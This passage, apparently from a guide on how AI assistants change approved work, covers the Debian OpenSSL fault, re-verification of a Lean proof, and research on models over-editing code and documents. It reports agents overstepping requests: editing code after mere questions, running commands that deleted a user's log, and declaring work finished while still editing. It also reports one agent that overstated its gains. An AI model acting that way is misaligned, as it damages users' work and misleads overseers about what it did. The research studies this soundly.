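The finance director could approve the monthly exchange-rate update in the same way. The director might specify the source of the rate and the cells that use it, require the regional totals to match the company total, and allow forecast profit to change by up to 5%. Moving the rate from 1.08 to 1.12 raises profit by 3.7%, so it would qualify. A new customer-loss figure wouldn't qualify, even if it changed profit by only 1%, because the approval covers only the exchange-rate update.

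The 5% has to be measured from the last version the director reviewed. If the assistant compared each forecast with the previous month's, the rate could rise by 4% each month for six months and every forecast would pass, even though profit would end up about 27% above the approved figure. To guard against this kind of drift, the FDA uses its guidance to have manufacturers compare a modified device with the version it most recently cleared and consider the combined effect of their changes.

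### Two lines that looked alike

The Debian OpenSSL fault mentioned at the start came from a change that went through something resembling approval. On 19 April 2006, Richard Kettlewell filed a report titled "valgrind-clean the RNG" (random number generator) with Debian (*Bug#363516*). Valgrind had warned that OpenSSL was reading memory before any program had written data to it, which is normally a mistake.

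*Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* (Edge, 2008) explains that the two similar lines each mixed the contents of a buffer, a temporary storage area, into the pool from which OpenSSL made its random numbers. The necessary line was in the input function, which programs use to add unpredictable data to the pool. The dispensable one was in the output function, which programs use to get random numbers. Programs give this function a buffer to fill, and OpenSSL mixed the buffer's existing contents into the pool before filling it.

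On 1 May the maintainer, Kurt Roeckx, asked OpenSSL's developers about removing both lines. Klimov (2008) quotes his message in the mailing-list thread *The perils of security tools*. Roeckx gave the file and line numbers, and the only effect he foresaw was that the pool might receive less randomness. He didn't show the surrounding functions, and, as a reader of Edge's article pointed out, he didn't send a patch.

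Ulf Möller, an OpenSSL developer, answered in favour the same day. Andres P (2010) argued that this settled the matter for a packager like Roeckx, since nobody has more authority over a program than its developers. Klimov guessed that no one at OpenSSL had checked which code the question was about. Both may be right, since Roeckx had an answer from someone with authority but nobody had approved a particular version for release. Debian closed the bug as fixed on 14 May.

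The fault became public on 13 May 2008, when Debian published a security advisory by Weimer (2008), *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, which credits Luciano Bello with the discovery. According to the Debian Wiki, keys generated with the affected software since 17 September 2006 are suspect. The software could produce only 32,767 different streams of numbers on each of three types of processor, and an attacker could try all 98,301.

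Installing the corrected library stopped Debian machines from making more weak keys, but the weak keys already in use still worked. People had copied them to servers that never ran Debian, and anyone who could guess the private half of a key could log in to those servers. Using a strong key of one common type, DSA, on an affected machine could also compromise that key. Debian switched off key-based logins on its own servers and reset every password.

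The change never got the proper review that Cox thought would have caught the fault. A reviewer who understood the generator would have asked what each function was for and seen that one could no longer do its job. Cox couldn't think of a plausible test, though one is easy to design with hindsight. Testers who generated 213 keys of the same kind, each under a randomly chosen process number, would have had about an even chance of finding two that matched. But nobody had a reason to run that test unless they already suspected the problem.

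OpenSSL's own code had made the mistake easier to make. A comment on the dispensable line noted that Purify, another debugging tool, flagged it, but didn't explain why that was harmless. In the same thread, Laurie (2008) quotes the code's original author, Eric Young, accepting some of the blame for this.

One of the two removals in Roeckx's change was sound. A patch from Debian (2010) still disables the line in the output function, and by then OpenSSL's code had a comment explaining what that line does. When users questioned the patch again, Roeckx (2013) replied in *Valgrind patch leftovers* that nothing was wrong with it. If he had proposed the two removals separately in 2006, the developers could have accepted the harmless one, and he would have had to justify the other on its own.

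### Replacing 17 million lines

Mathematicians had a much larger change to re-verify in November 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

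Volunteers checked the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it because the formal statement of the hypothesis was correct, the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Lean code doesn't always match the claim it accompanies. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, reports that OpenAI had recently released 290 theorems with Lean code, and that in about 38 cases the code didn't even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

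The verified proof was correct but unwieldy. According to Jay's Chinese technology report, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (2026), the proof took about 21 hours to compile on a powerful machine, and only one of its files contained comments. Volunteers tried deleting everything the final theorems didn't use, but that would have removed at most 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a rewrite in two editions. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines and includes explanations and a guide. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines and compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary computer. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the original and the rewrite prove the same five theorems, identically stated, which also cover a wider family of functions.

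The experts' vetting of the statement therefore still applied, and only the machine checks needed repeating. Rubinstein's team had rerun them all on the compact edition by 26 November. All 794 modules compiled, the theorems used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and six checking programs accepted the proof after a five-hour run.

Rubinstein also disclosed that his team ran the final comparison without the sandbox that normally isolates the proof's code, because the university's computers didn't allow it. Andrew Sutherland at MIT ran the comparison with the sandbox and got the same result. Sutherland had set a good example with the original proof. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) listed each check beside its result and noted which checks were still running.

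A reviewer can't tell from a change's size alone how much checking it needs. Sernau's rewrite changed millions of lines safely, while Roeckx's two-line change caused a security disaster. Lean could check everything that mattered about the new proof, as long as the statement stayed the same, but Debian had no automatic check that the random numbers were still unpredictable. Most office documents, including the forecast, are more like the Debian code, because no automatic check covers everything that matters in them.

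Sernau's team also published its version alongside the original. People relying on the 17 million lines didn't have to switch, and anyone who doubts the short proof can go back to the long one. Keeping both versions available is usually the best way to offer a large unrequested improvement, as long as people know which is which.

### A procedure for changing approved work

These cases suggest five steps, which take a few minutes for a spreadsheet and much longer for an aircraft. The delegate should follow them once someone with authority has asked for or agreed to the change.

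1. *Keep the baseline.* Save the approved version where the new work can't overwrite it, and record which version it is.
2. *Separate requested from unrequested changes.* Put the requested and necessary edits in one version. If the principal has agreed to look at an optional improvement, put that in another, so that rejecting the improvement doesn't hold up the job.
3. *Describe each change.* State what was there before, what is there now, why it changed and what effect it has. Calling a change "minor" is a judgement, so give the approver enough information to disagree.
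4. *Re-verify.* Compare the new version with the baseline to find edits nobody intended. Run every relevant checker again, and ask someone who understands the work to examine whatever the checkers can't test. Then get the sign-off.
5. *Keep a way back.* Explain how to restore the old version, and find out who has already used the new one. At Debian, restoring the deleted line took moments, but users had to find and replace their keys one by one.

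Exact comparison is especially useful with spreadsheets because one edit can change hundreds of displayed numbers. The delegate should compare the formulas and typed values separately from the calculated results. After the exchange-rate update, only two cells should have new contents, but every dollar figure that depends on them should have a new result. If a dollar figure hasn't changed, the assistant may have missed another typed rate.

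### A change note for the forecast

The assistant could send the following note with the updated workbook. The version numbers, cell references and date are invented.

> **Europe profit forecast, version 8: for the finance director's approval**
>
> Could you answer one question before the board uses this forecast? Version 8 assumes that 2% of customers leave each year, but the customer history sheet shows about 5% in each of the last three years. Is 2% deliberate? At 5%, profit would be about $15.4 million instead of $16.8 million.
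>
> Version 8 has two edits compared with version 7, which you approved on 12 November:
>
> | Cell | Version 7 | Version 8 | Reason |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | Assumptions, B4 | 1.08 | 1.12 | Requested by the analyst |
> | Costs, D17 | 1.08, typed into the formula | 1.12, typed into the formula | Needed so that sales and costs use the same rate |
>
> Together they raise forecast profit from $16.2 million to $16.8 million. If a supplier contract fixes the rate for these costs at 1.08, the second edit is wrong and profit should be $17.8 million. The workbook doesn't mention such a contract, and nobody has checked the contract itself.
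>
> The regional totals match the company total, and a comparison with version 7 found no other edited formulas or typed values. A separate calculation, (€40 million − €25 million) × 1.12, also gives $16.8 million.
>
> Your earlier approval covers version 7 only. That version is unchanged in the "Approved" folder, and version 8 has not gone to the board.
>
> A lookup table could replace the long shipping cost formula, which version 8 leaves alone. A separate version with the table is available on request.

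The shipping idea needs no reply. The cover sheet in version 8 should say "awaiting approval" until the director answers.

The director can then reply, "Version 8 approved. Keep 2%, because the new contracts start in January." The assistant should save that reply with the workbook so the next delegate can find the reason for the 2%.

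## Making a requested edit without altering the rest

The assistant's change note lists two edited cells, and the finance director can rely on it only if every other cell is unchanged. AI systems often change more than they were asked to. Some extra changes are deliberate, such as a safety check added while repairing a program, and others are accidental, such as a figure miscopied from a long table. Researchers have measured both kinds, mostly in program code, where tests can show that a repair works before anyone judges whether it changed too much.

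### Measuring the extra

*Over-editing* means changing more of an existing work than the requested change needs. To measure it, researchers have to know how small the edit could have been, and in real work they rarely do. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, solved this by putting one or two small bugs into each of 400 short, working Python functions from a standard set of programming problems. For example, they shifted a position in a list by one or changed "less than" to "less than or equal to". They kept a damaged function only if it failed its tests.

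The smallest known repair is then to undo the damage. Half of these repairs change a single *token* (one word, number or symbol in the code), and none changes more than two lines.

The *edit distance* between two versions is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Zhu and colleagues divide it by the number of tokens in the longer version, so that the result, *d*, lies between 0 and 1. The *excess edit distance* is the size of the model's edit minus the size of the known repair:

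excess = d(model's version, damaged version) − d(known repair, damaged version)

Suppose a one-line program should calculate the price of an order, but it subtracts the shipping fee instead of adding it:

```
return price * quantity - shipping
```

The line has six tokens, and replacing the minus sign repairs it, so the known repair has a distance of 1/6, or about 0.17. A model that changes only the sign has an excess of 0. Another model might correct the sign and also add a check:

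```
if quantity < 0:
    return 0
return price * quantity + shipping
```

This version has 13 tokens and takes one replacement and seven insertions to reach. The distance is 8/13, or about 0.62, and the excess is about 0.45. The same two extra lines would count for much less in a longer function. If the company records returned goods as negative quantities, this seemingly prudent check makes the program value every return at zero. Both versions would pass tests that use only ordinary orders.

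Programmers' opinions agree closely with this measure. Three developers with five to ten years of experience compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had written them. When most of them judged one repair easier to review, it had the smaller excess 95% of the time. The figure was 97% when they judged which repair was more faithful to the original.

A large excess doesn't prove over-editing, because the model may have found a different but equally valid fix. One person examined 100 working repairs with a high excess and judged that 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. The valid alternatives made up about 18% of the clear cases.

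### What models add

Zhu and colleagues gave one of their damaged functions to 20 models, five times each. The function had an off-by-one error in a boundary, and changing a single line made all five of its tests pass. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Its new code checked the inputs, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve, and it passed the same five tests. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of lines added ranged from 2 to 60.

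A model that is good at fixing bugs may still change more code than necessary. At their highest reasoning settings, Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 91% of the functions with an average excess of 0.07, while GPT-5.5 repaired 82% with an average excess of 0.30. Extra reasoning made some models' edits smaller and others' larger. In one model family, the largest model made bigger unnecessary edits than the second largest.

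Zhu and colleagues also grouped 530 working repairs, each with an excess of at least 0.5, by what the models had done. A repair can fall into more than one group.

| What the model did | Share of the 530 repairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Added broad checks or fallbacks | 64.2% | GPT-5.5 had to correct one condition and also added code to parse several other kinds of input |
| Solved the problem again from scratch | 63.2% | DeepSeek V3.2 replaced a simple count of fruit with its own dictionaries and loops |
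| Changed the output or side effects | 34.7% | GPT-5.5 saved processor readings as a single list instead of one record per line |
| Added features | 23.6% | DeepSeek V3.2 had to fix two numbers and also gave a chart new lines, a legend and a grid |
| Added backup resources | 3.2% | GPT-5.5 wrote in its own list of common words in case the usual list was missing |

Changes to the output are probably the most dangerous. Another program that reads the processor readings one line at a time would stop working, even though the repaired function passes its own tests. The 34.7% figure is rough, however, because GPT-5.5 did the sorting, and when five models sorted a sample independently, they agreed less about this group than about any other.

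Rewrites this large made up about 6% (530) of the 8,195 working repairs by five models. About half of all the working repairs had an excess of 0.1 or less.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores a model's repairs on precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of the model's edited lines that the repair needed, and *recall* is the share of the bugs that the model fixed. If a program has two one-line bugs, and a model fixes both but edits ten lines, recall is 100% and precision is 20%. For single-line bugs, the scoring also gives full credit to a valid alternative fix that needs up to two more lines.

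Chai and colleagues told every model to make minimal edits. GPT-5.1-Codex still had a precision of only 39.7%, although 76.1% of its programs passed their tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about as often (75.7%) but had a precision of 71.8%. The figures would probably be better on typical work, because they had removed 1,838 problems that at least seven of the nine models solved perfectly. On a separate set with longer bugs, some of them in large files from real projects, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached 77.8%, and GPT-5.5 reached 60.9%.

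When models could try again after failing tests, they fixed more bugs, but their precision stayed the same or fell. Claude Code had a precision of about 50% even though it could run the tests. Tests show whether a program works, but they give an agent no reason to remove unnecessary edits.

Too much editing can also do direct harm. Chai and colleagues found that in 39% of failed repairs where the model had made some correct edits, it had fixed every original bug but introduced a new error. Programmers call it a *regression* when a change breaks something that worked before.

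### Asking for a smaller edit

The simplest way to get a smaller edit is to ask for one. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary request ended with "Fix and complete my function." A second version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Across 50 model settings, the extra words lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 percentage points. The repairs also added about a quarter less complexity, measured by how much branching and nesting a reader has to follow.

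The excess fell in all 50 settings. GPT-5.5's excess fell by nearly half, to 0.16, but that was still about twice Claude Opus 4.7's excess without the extra words. Some of the improvement may come from the ordinary request's use of the word "complete", which could suggest that something is missing.

The higher success rate is encouraging, because other cautious instructions have had bad side effects. When Gloaguen and colleagues told agents to make no changes if they couldn't reproduce a bug, the agents also left more faulty repairs in place. Zhu and colleagues' instruction limits how much a model changes without suggesting that it might leave everything unchanged.

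Stricter wording can shrink edits further. For one small model, Qwen3-14B, the excess fell from 0.123 to 0.074 with the plain request to preserve code, to 0.035 with a request for the smallest possible patch, and to 0.024 with a three-line limit. The three-line limit led to slightly fewer successful repairs than the other two instructions, even though every bug needed at most two lines. Outside an experiment, the person setting the limit may not know how many lines the job takes. A one-cell limit on the exchange-rate update, for example, would have ruled out the necessary correction to the cost formula.

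When Chai and colleagues let models debug however they liked, without asking for small edits, precision fell for every model they tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 40 percentage points. It had kept its edits small mainly because it was instructed to, so a user who forgets to ask for a small edit may get a very different result.

Prompting was much less reliable in Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues' *CROCODIL* (2026). They tested whether a model edits code more heavily when another model wrote it, as can happen when colleagues use different assistants. They collected functions from accepted pull requests in the programming language Rust. Five models each wrote their own versions of the functions from before the pull requests, and the researchers kept the versions that passed the tests and weren't too similar to the originals. Each model then made the pull requests' changes to its own versions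 and to the other models' versions.

For each task, the researchers scored the smallest edit by any of the five models as 0 and the largest as 1. The four *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, changed their own code less than another model's in 14 of 16 comparisons, although only seven of the differences were statistically significant. Qwen3.5 35B, for example, averaged 0.24 on its own code and 0.38 on code by Olmo3 7B. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model that wasn't open-weight, did not change its own code less.

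In one case, Olmo3 7B was editing Qwen's code and also renamed the variable "tmp_dir" to "td". A rename like this is harmless on its own, but a reviewer has to check every place the name appears. If two assistants with different habits take turns on a file, each may keep changing the other's style.

Zhong and colleagues report that telling models to make the smallest possible edit didn't consistently make edits smaller or more successful. Their study used a different task from Zhu and colleagues' study, and different models. Zhong and colleagues tested open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while Zhu and colleagues tested mainly large commercial and open models. Size can't fully explain the different results, because Zhu and colleagues' instruction also worked on open-weight models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

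The task probably matters more. Repairing one wrong symbol in a ten-line function has an obvious smallest fix. Zhong and colleagues asked for changes that real projects had made to functions of 20 to 200 lines, and nobody knew how small those edits could be. Their measure also counts the part of the edit that the request needs, so trimming the unnecessary part changes the score less. Neither team tried the other's task, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributed. Both teams also trained models to make smaller edits, which doesn't depend on a user remembering to ask.

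### Knowing when to stop

*Refactoring* means reorganizing code without changing what it does. It has no natural end, because there is always another way to arrange a program. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) used refactoring to test whether coding agents would stop once the code was in good shape. The 60 Java codebases in the study were already fairly clean and consisted of 50 short solutions to textbook problems and 10 highly graded student projects.

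An AI model played a user who asked a coding agent for more refactoring ten times in a row, without saying what to change or why. The agents tested were OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, running five models between them. They made no edits in 454 of 3,000 turns, or about 15%.

Most of the gains in quality came in the first turn, when the code became less complex and showed fewer signs of poor design. Later edits hardly improved these measures and made parts of the programs depend more on each other, which usually makes code harder to change.

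On the short programs, Claude Opus 4.8 first left the code unchanged after about three turns on average, while the GPT models usually kept editing almost until the end. Before first leaving the code unchanged, each model changed a total of 8 to 31 times as many lines as the original program had. For the student projects, which had about 1,400 to 2,100 lines, the total was 0.5 to 0.9 times the original length.

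Agents that stopped editing often started again. Opus 4.8 was the quickest to stop on the short programs, but further requests led it to make changes totaling nearly seven times the programs' original length. Models also declared code finished while still editing it in the same turn. On the student projects, Opus 4.8 made edits in 72% of the turns in which it said the code needed no more work.

Jiang and colleagues found these declarations by searching for key phrases, so in some of them the model may have meant only that one part was fine while it worked on another. Their accuracy figures imply that about 600 replies across all five models matched the phrases, and that about 170 of those included edits.

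The users in this experiment kept asking for changes, so it tests whether agents stop, not whether they act without being asked. Jiang and colleagues treat continued editing of clean code as "over-compliance", but a user who asks for more refactoring has requested some kind of edit. The agent fails by not warning the user that more work is no longer helping. In 61% of the turns without edits, the agent asked for a concrete goal, which is better than another rewrite. If an analyst keeps telling an assistant to "tidy the model a bit more", the assistant should say after the first round that most of the benefit is already there.

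### Damage nobody intended

A model can also corrupt a document while trying to do exactly what someone asked. Laban and colleagues' benchmark, DELEGATE-52, measures this accidental damage with the round trips described earlier. The original document serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to prepare one, which let the researchers cover 52 fields.

Each field had its own comparison program, designed not to count harmless differences. A recipe's score is 40% ingredients, 40% steps and 20% tips. Writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg doesn't change the score, but changing 200 g to 800 g lowers it sharply. Each edit took place in a new session, and the model also received related files that it didn't need.

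Over 20 edits, the three best models at the time lost about 25% of the content on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT 5.4 71.5%. With Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved at least 98%. Python was the only one of the 52 fields in which most models did so well, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in just 11. An assistant that handles code reliably may therefore not be as reliable with a ledger or a piece of sheet music.

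Longer documents were damaged more. GPT 5.4 preserved 91% of documents with about 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that AI models process) but only 60% of those with about 10,000. Removing the irrelevant files raised its usual score from 71.5% to 77.8%. Weaker models mostly lost content, while the best ones more often kept content but introduced errors into it, which are harder to notice.

Splitting, merging and categorizing material did more damage than making local changes to the text. Updating an exchange rate is a local change, so the 25% loss is not a prediction for that kind of edit.

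Four GPT models did worse when Laban and colleagues gave them simple tools for reading files, writing files and running code. Scores fell by about 6 points on average, and by about 3 points for GPT 5.4. The researchers had expected that tools might help, because a model could then change part of a file instead of writing all of it again. But the older models in particular rarely used code to edit and mostly wrote the files out again themselves.

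After the paper attracted attention, its publisher, Microsoft, clarified it in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps. Strong models lost roughly 19% to 34% of the content over 20 edits, but less than 1% on average in Python. The measure of damage didn't cover whether models completed the tasks or would have satisfied users.

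Microsoft also pointed out that the simple tools in the experiment don't represent commercial products, which can reduce the damage through repeated checks, specialized software and human oversight. That is plausible, but Microsoft gave no figures for how much these measures help. The models alone were not reliable enough, which is a reason to use such checks.

*WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems, including a newer model, on 642 short edits in Microsoft Word, such as making a word bold or inserting and labelling a chart. It checked whether the requested change was there and whether certain other things, such as the surrounding text or the number of tables, had stayed the same.

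Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 completed 87.1% of the jobs correctly, compared with an average of 82.8% for three people. The other systems completed between 44.5% and 66.7%. Opus 5 returned 59 documents with mistakes. The main mistake was an unrequested change in only one of them, and a change to the wrong part of the document in four. In most of the rest, the requested item was there but had the wrong setting or internal structure.

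On these jobs, Opus 5 rarely changed anything it should have left alone. But the documents were artificial and simple, the checks covered only the properties the researchers had chosen, and each job started with a fresh document. Making twenty edits in a row to a real ledger would be a much harder test.

### Working methods

These findings favour editing a file in place over producing a new copy. An assistant that rewrites a whole workbook could get any cell wrong, even one unrelated to the request. A *patch* replaces only the specified content.

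Rewriting a whole file to make one edit can also erase other people's work. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant asked to retitle a paper. After the assistant reads the file, a co-author rewrites part of the text. The assistant then saves its own full copy with the new title, which erases the co-author's changes. The title is right and the paper still compiles, so nothing alerts the assistant or the co-author to the loss.

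The proposed remedy is a written limit on each edit, which software enforces. The limit specifies the version the edit starts from, the files the assistant may change, the maximum number of changed lines and some passages that must remain. In the example of changing a title, it allows two changed lines in one file and protects the author's name and two section labels. The assistant sees a preview of the result, and the software saves exactly that version or nothing. If someone else has changed the file in the meantime, the assistant has to start again from the new version.

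In tests, Chen and colleagues deliberately introduced faults while small AI models edited scientific documents. When the models used plain patches, 132 faults got into the saved files in 180 runs, and the models completed 46 tasks safely. When the models replaced whole files, no faults got through, but they completed 8 of 179 tasks. With enforced limits that one AI model had drafted, no faults got through and the models completed 161 of 180 tasks.

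These figures show that a small patch can still be unsafe, but not how often such problems occur in ordinary work, because the researchers planted all of the faults. In a further test, Git merged 176 of 180 edits without a conflict, yet 123 of the planted faults got through. Git can detect when two people have changed the same lines, but it has no information about which lines the assistant was allowed to change.

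For the exchange-rate request, the limit would specify version 7 of the workbook, allow edits to the rate on the assumptions sheet and the number typed into the cost formula, and protect every other formula and typed value. If the assistant finds a third typed 1.08, it should ask for a wider limit and explain why. An overly tight limit can stop necessary work. Chen and colleagues found that limits written by the people who designed the tasks led to slightly fewer completed edits than limits drafted by AI models. These limits can't show that 1.12 is the right rate, so somebody still has to check the edit.

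#### Comparing what should not have changed

The comparison with the baseline works best if the assistant lists beforehand the parts it expects to change. The assistant should treat any other difference as a mistake until it can explain why the difference is there. Comparing the two versions exactly with software is much better than asking a model whether they look the same. When Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 judge how similar documents were, its scores agreed only moderately with those of their comparison programs.

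If the job moves content around, a line-by-line comparison may mark everything as new, so the assistant has to compare the contents instead. After splitting a ledger into separate files, for example, it can match each entry by date, payee and amount. Counting the entries will reveal a missing one but not a wrong payee, which is the kind of error stronger models tend to make. Even the totals can match if two mistakes cancel out.

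An edit can also look right on the page but cause problems later. Park and colleagues describe a document in which an assistant typed bullet characters in front of each line instead of creating a list in Word, so Word won't treat the lines as a list when someone edits them.

#### Reading the diff before delivery

Finally, the assistant should read its own diff. For each change, it should be able to point to the words in the request that call for the change or explain why the job fails without it. If it can do neither, it should remove the change and, if the idea is good, mention it separately. Even a short diff needs a careful reading, especially in prose, where a few new words can change an essay's argument.

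When the assistant isn't sure whether an edit is needed, it can undo it and run the checks again. Chai and colleagues use a similar method to find which of a model's edits a repair depends on. If a check fails, the edit was probably necessary. If everything still passes, the edit may be unnecessary, or the checks may not cover it. For example, undoing the correction to the cost formula would leave the regional totals matching but make the forecast wrong.

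On a long job, the assistant should make these comparisons after every step. Laban and colleagues found that a few large failures caused most of the damage. Such failures are much easier to repair when the last good copy is only one step old.

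## What users want from AI edits

In a study by Zhu and colleagues, developers who compared repairs found small ones easier to review, but some users are glad when an assistant does more than they asked. Researchers have studied what users say about AI edits, which edits they accept or undo, and what happens to the work afterwards, and the results don't always match. For example, the finance director might complain that the assistant rebuilt the shipping formula, keep the new one anyway, and discover three months later that it produced a wrong price.

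### Programmers working with an agent

In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, on 33 open problems in projects they had worked on before. The developers thought aloud as they worked and sent the agent 269 prompts. About half of the prompts, including many questions about how existing code worked, asked for no change to the code. The agent changed the code anyway after 38% of these prompts.

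One developer was pleased that the agent had "anticipated what I wanted to do", but another had to reject the extra changes and send a second prompt telling it to make only the requested one. Unrequested commands could do more harm than unrequested edits, because developers can undo an edit in their editor but can't always undo a command. While one developer was reading a log of test results, the agent ran new tests that deleted the log. Another developer gave up on a problem after a long series of commands broke the working setup.

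The developers rejected only 10% of the agent's code changes, but this rate is a poor measure of their satisfaction because they usually kept a flawed change and worked on it. In 52% of their requests for code changes, they asked the agent to revise something it had already written. They were also warier of long responses, and stopped the agent early in 39% of those with more than three actions, compared with 9% of the shorter ones.

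Users may not consider an idea that an agent suggests instead of carrying out. The agent offered follow-up suggestions in 62% of its responses, and the developers replied to only 7% of those suggestions. Most were vague, and they often proposed moving on when the current change still needed work. The suggestions that got replies were more specific, such as an offer to show how to replace one piece of code with an existing component. One developer asked the agent whether a change might have any negative consequences and learned of unnecessary checks elsewhere in the code.

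Most of the developers had never used this kind of agent, and Kumar and colleagues asked them to use it for everything they could. Their employer also promotes AI products. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is several generations old, so the 38% is a poor guide to how often current agents overstep.

More experienced users also want to stay in charge. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 developers with at least three years of professional experience and surveyed 99 others. All 13 controlled the design, the code or both, and the nine who let an agent write code in their own field reviewed every change it made. One developer was rewriting an unfamiliar project himself and using the agent only for explanations. He said "well, that's not nice" when the agent modified a file he was editing.

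The survey respondents reported modifying the agent's code about half the time, yet they rated their enjoyment of working with agents at 5.1 out of 6. Huang and colleagues recruited them through AI-related projects, so they were probably more enthusiastic about agents than most programmers. Still, their answers show that people can enjoy using an agent even when they correct much of its work.

Experienced users tend to prefer occasional check-ins to constant questions. *Hedwig* (2026), which presents a system that adjusts how much freedom an agent has, surveyed 21 of these users. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most common worries were subtle bugs that pass review and losing their own understanding of the code. Even a correct unrequested improvement can reduce that understanding, because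 the code no longer works the way its owner remembers.

### Complaints and deletions in real sessions

Larger studies use records of people's ordinary work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to search 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it did. The search found 16,118 episodes, some of which fitted more than one category.

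In 10.2% of the episodes, the agent went beyond the request on its own initiative, such as by treating a question as permission to change the code or a narrow task as a reason to add new infrastructure. Agents broke an explicit instruction more often, in 38.3% of episodes. For example, one developer wanted a minimal change to let a database column hold empty values, and the agent turned it into a full migration workflow.

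In episodes whose outcome was recorded, developers usually told the agent to fix the problem. They took over themselves in 13.3% of the cases where the agent overreached, compared with 5.5% of all cases. Tang and colleagues suggest that it is easier to click "undo" than to describe what the agent should put back.

These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents overreach. They also leave out extra changes that users missed, quietly removed or welcomed, and omitting the welcome ones makes unrequested improvements look unpopular. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of complaints about overreach fell, while the share about broken instructions rose.

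*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) also measures how much of the agents' code people kept. It covers almost 18,000 sessions, and Tang and colleagues used an earlier release of the collection, so the two studies partly describe the same people. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote reached a commit, and users deleted 29.8%. Users pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, although this includes reports that something didn't work. Claude Code, the most common agent in the collection, stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

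Users kept more of the agent's code, 65.0%, in sessions where it wrote almost everything they committed. That doesn't necessarily mean the code was better, since an automatic scanner found that these commits introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 in commits that people wrote themselves. Baumann and colleagues point out that users may have kept more because they checked less.

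### What happens in shared projects

When an agent proposes a change to a shared project, the maintainers' decision is on record, but their reasons often aren't. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected 46.4% of the agents' proposed fixes in its data. A rejection doesn't always mean that they disliked the fix. Of the 353 rejected pull requests examined in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), 35.7% had visible technical failures, 31.2% were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no stated reason. In the sample for *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), the share without clear feedback was 67.9%.

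There are some signs that maintainers dislike excess. In that last study, "oversized" was one of the reasons for rejection that applied only to agents' pull requests. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites two other studies in which maintainers accepted larger agent changes less often, though larger changes may also be harder to get right.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes a pull request in a graphics project for the game *Skyrim*. GitHub's agent, Copilot, stored the results of some repeated lookups to save time, and edited eight other files to use them. A reviewer asked what this would save in practice. Copilot replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described", and the pull request closed four hours after it opened.

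Maintainers were much more welcoming in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), where they merged 322 of 438 agent pull requests that reorganized code (73.5%). Rebuilding the shipping formula would be this kind of change. The figures don't show how many of the maintainers had asked for the work. Maintainers also accepted changes that didn't improve the code by every measure. Of the merged changes, 129 introduced new warnings from a code-quality tool, and 27 introduced new security warnings.

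Developers don't seem to regret accepting agents' code especially often. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reversed 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. But they reversed commits from another agent, OpenHands, 34% more often than human commits. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines of code in 215 projects and found that people didn't modify agents' code any sooner than human code.

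Other studies are less favourable. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compares their methods. In one of the studies it covers, agents' code lasted about as long as human code but needed corrections about one and a half times as often. All of these studies follow only code that maintainers had accepted. Code can also survive because nobody has noticed its faults, as happened at Debian.

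### Mathematicians delete more than agents do

People who run a project often treat its existing contents less carefully than an agent would. In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) used the histories of nine mathematical projects written in Lean. For each change a person had made, they gave three AI agents the project as it was just before that change and asked them to take the next step towards completing it. They then compared the agents' edits with the person's.

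A *definition* here is any named building block of a proof, including a theorem.

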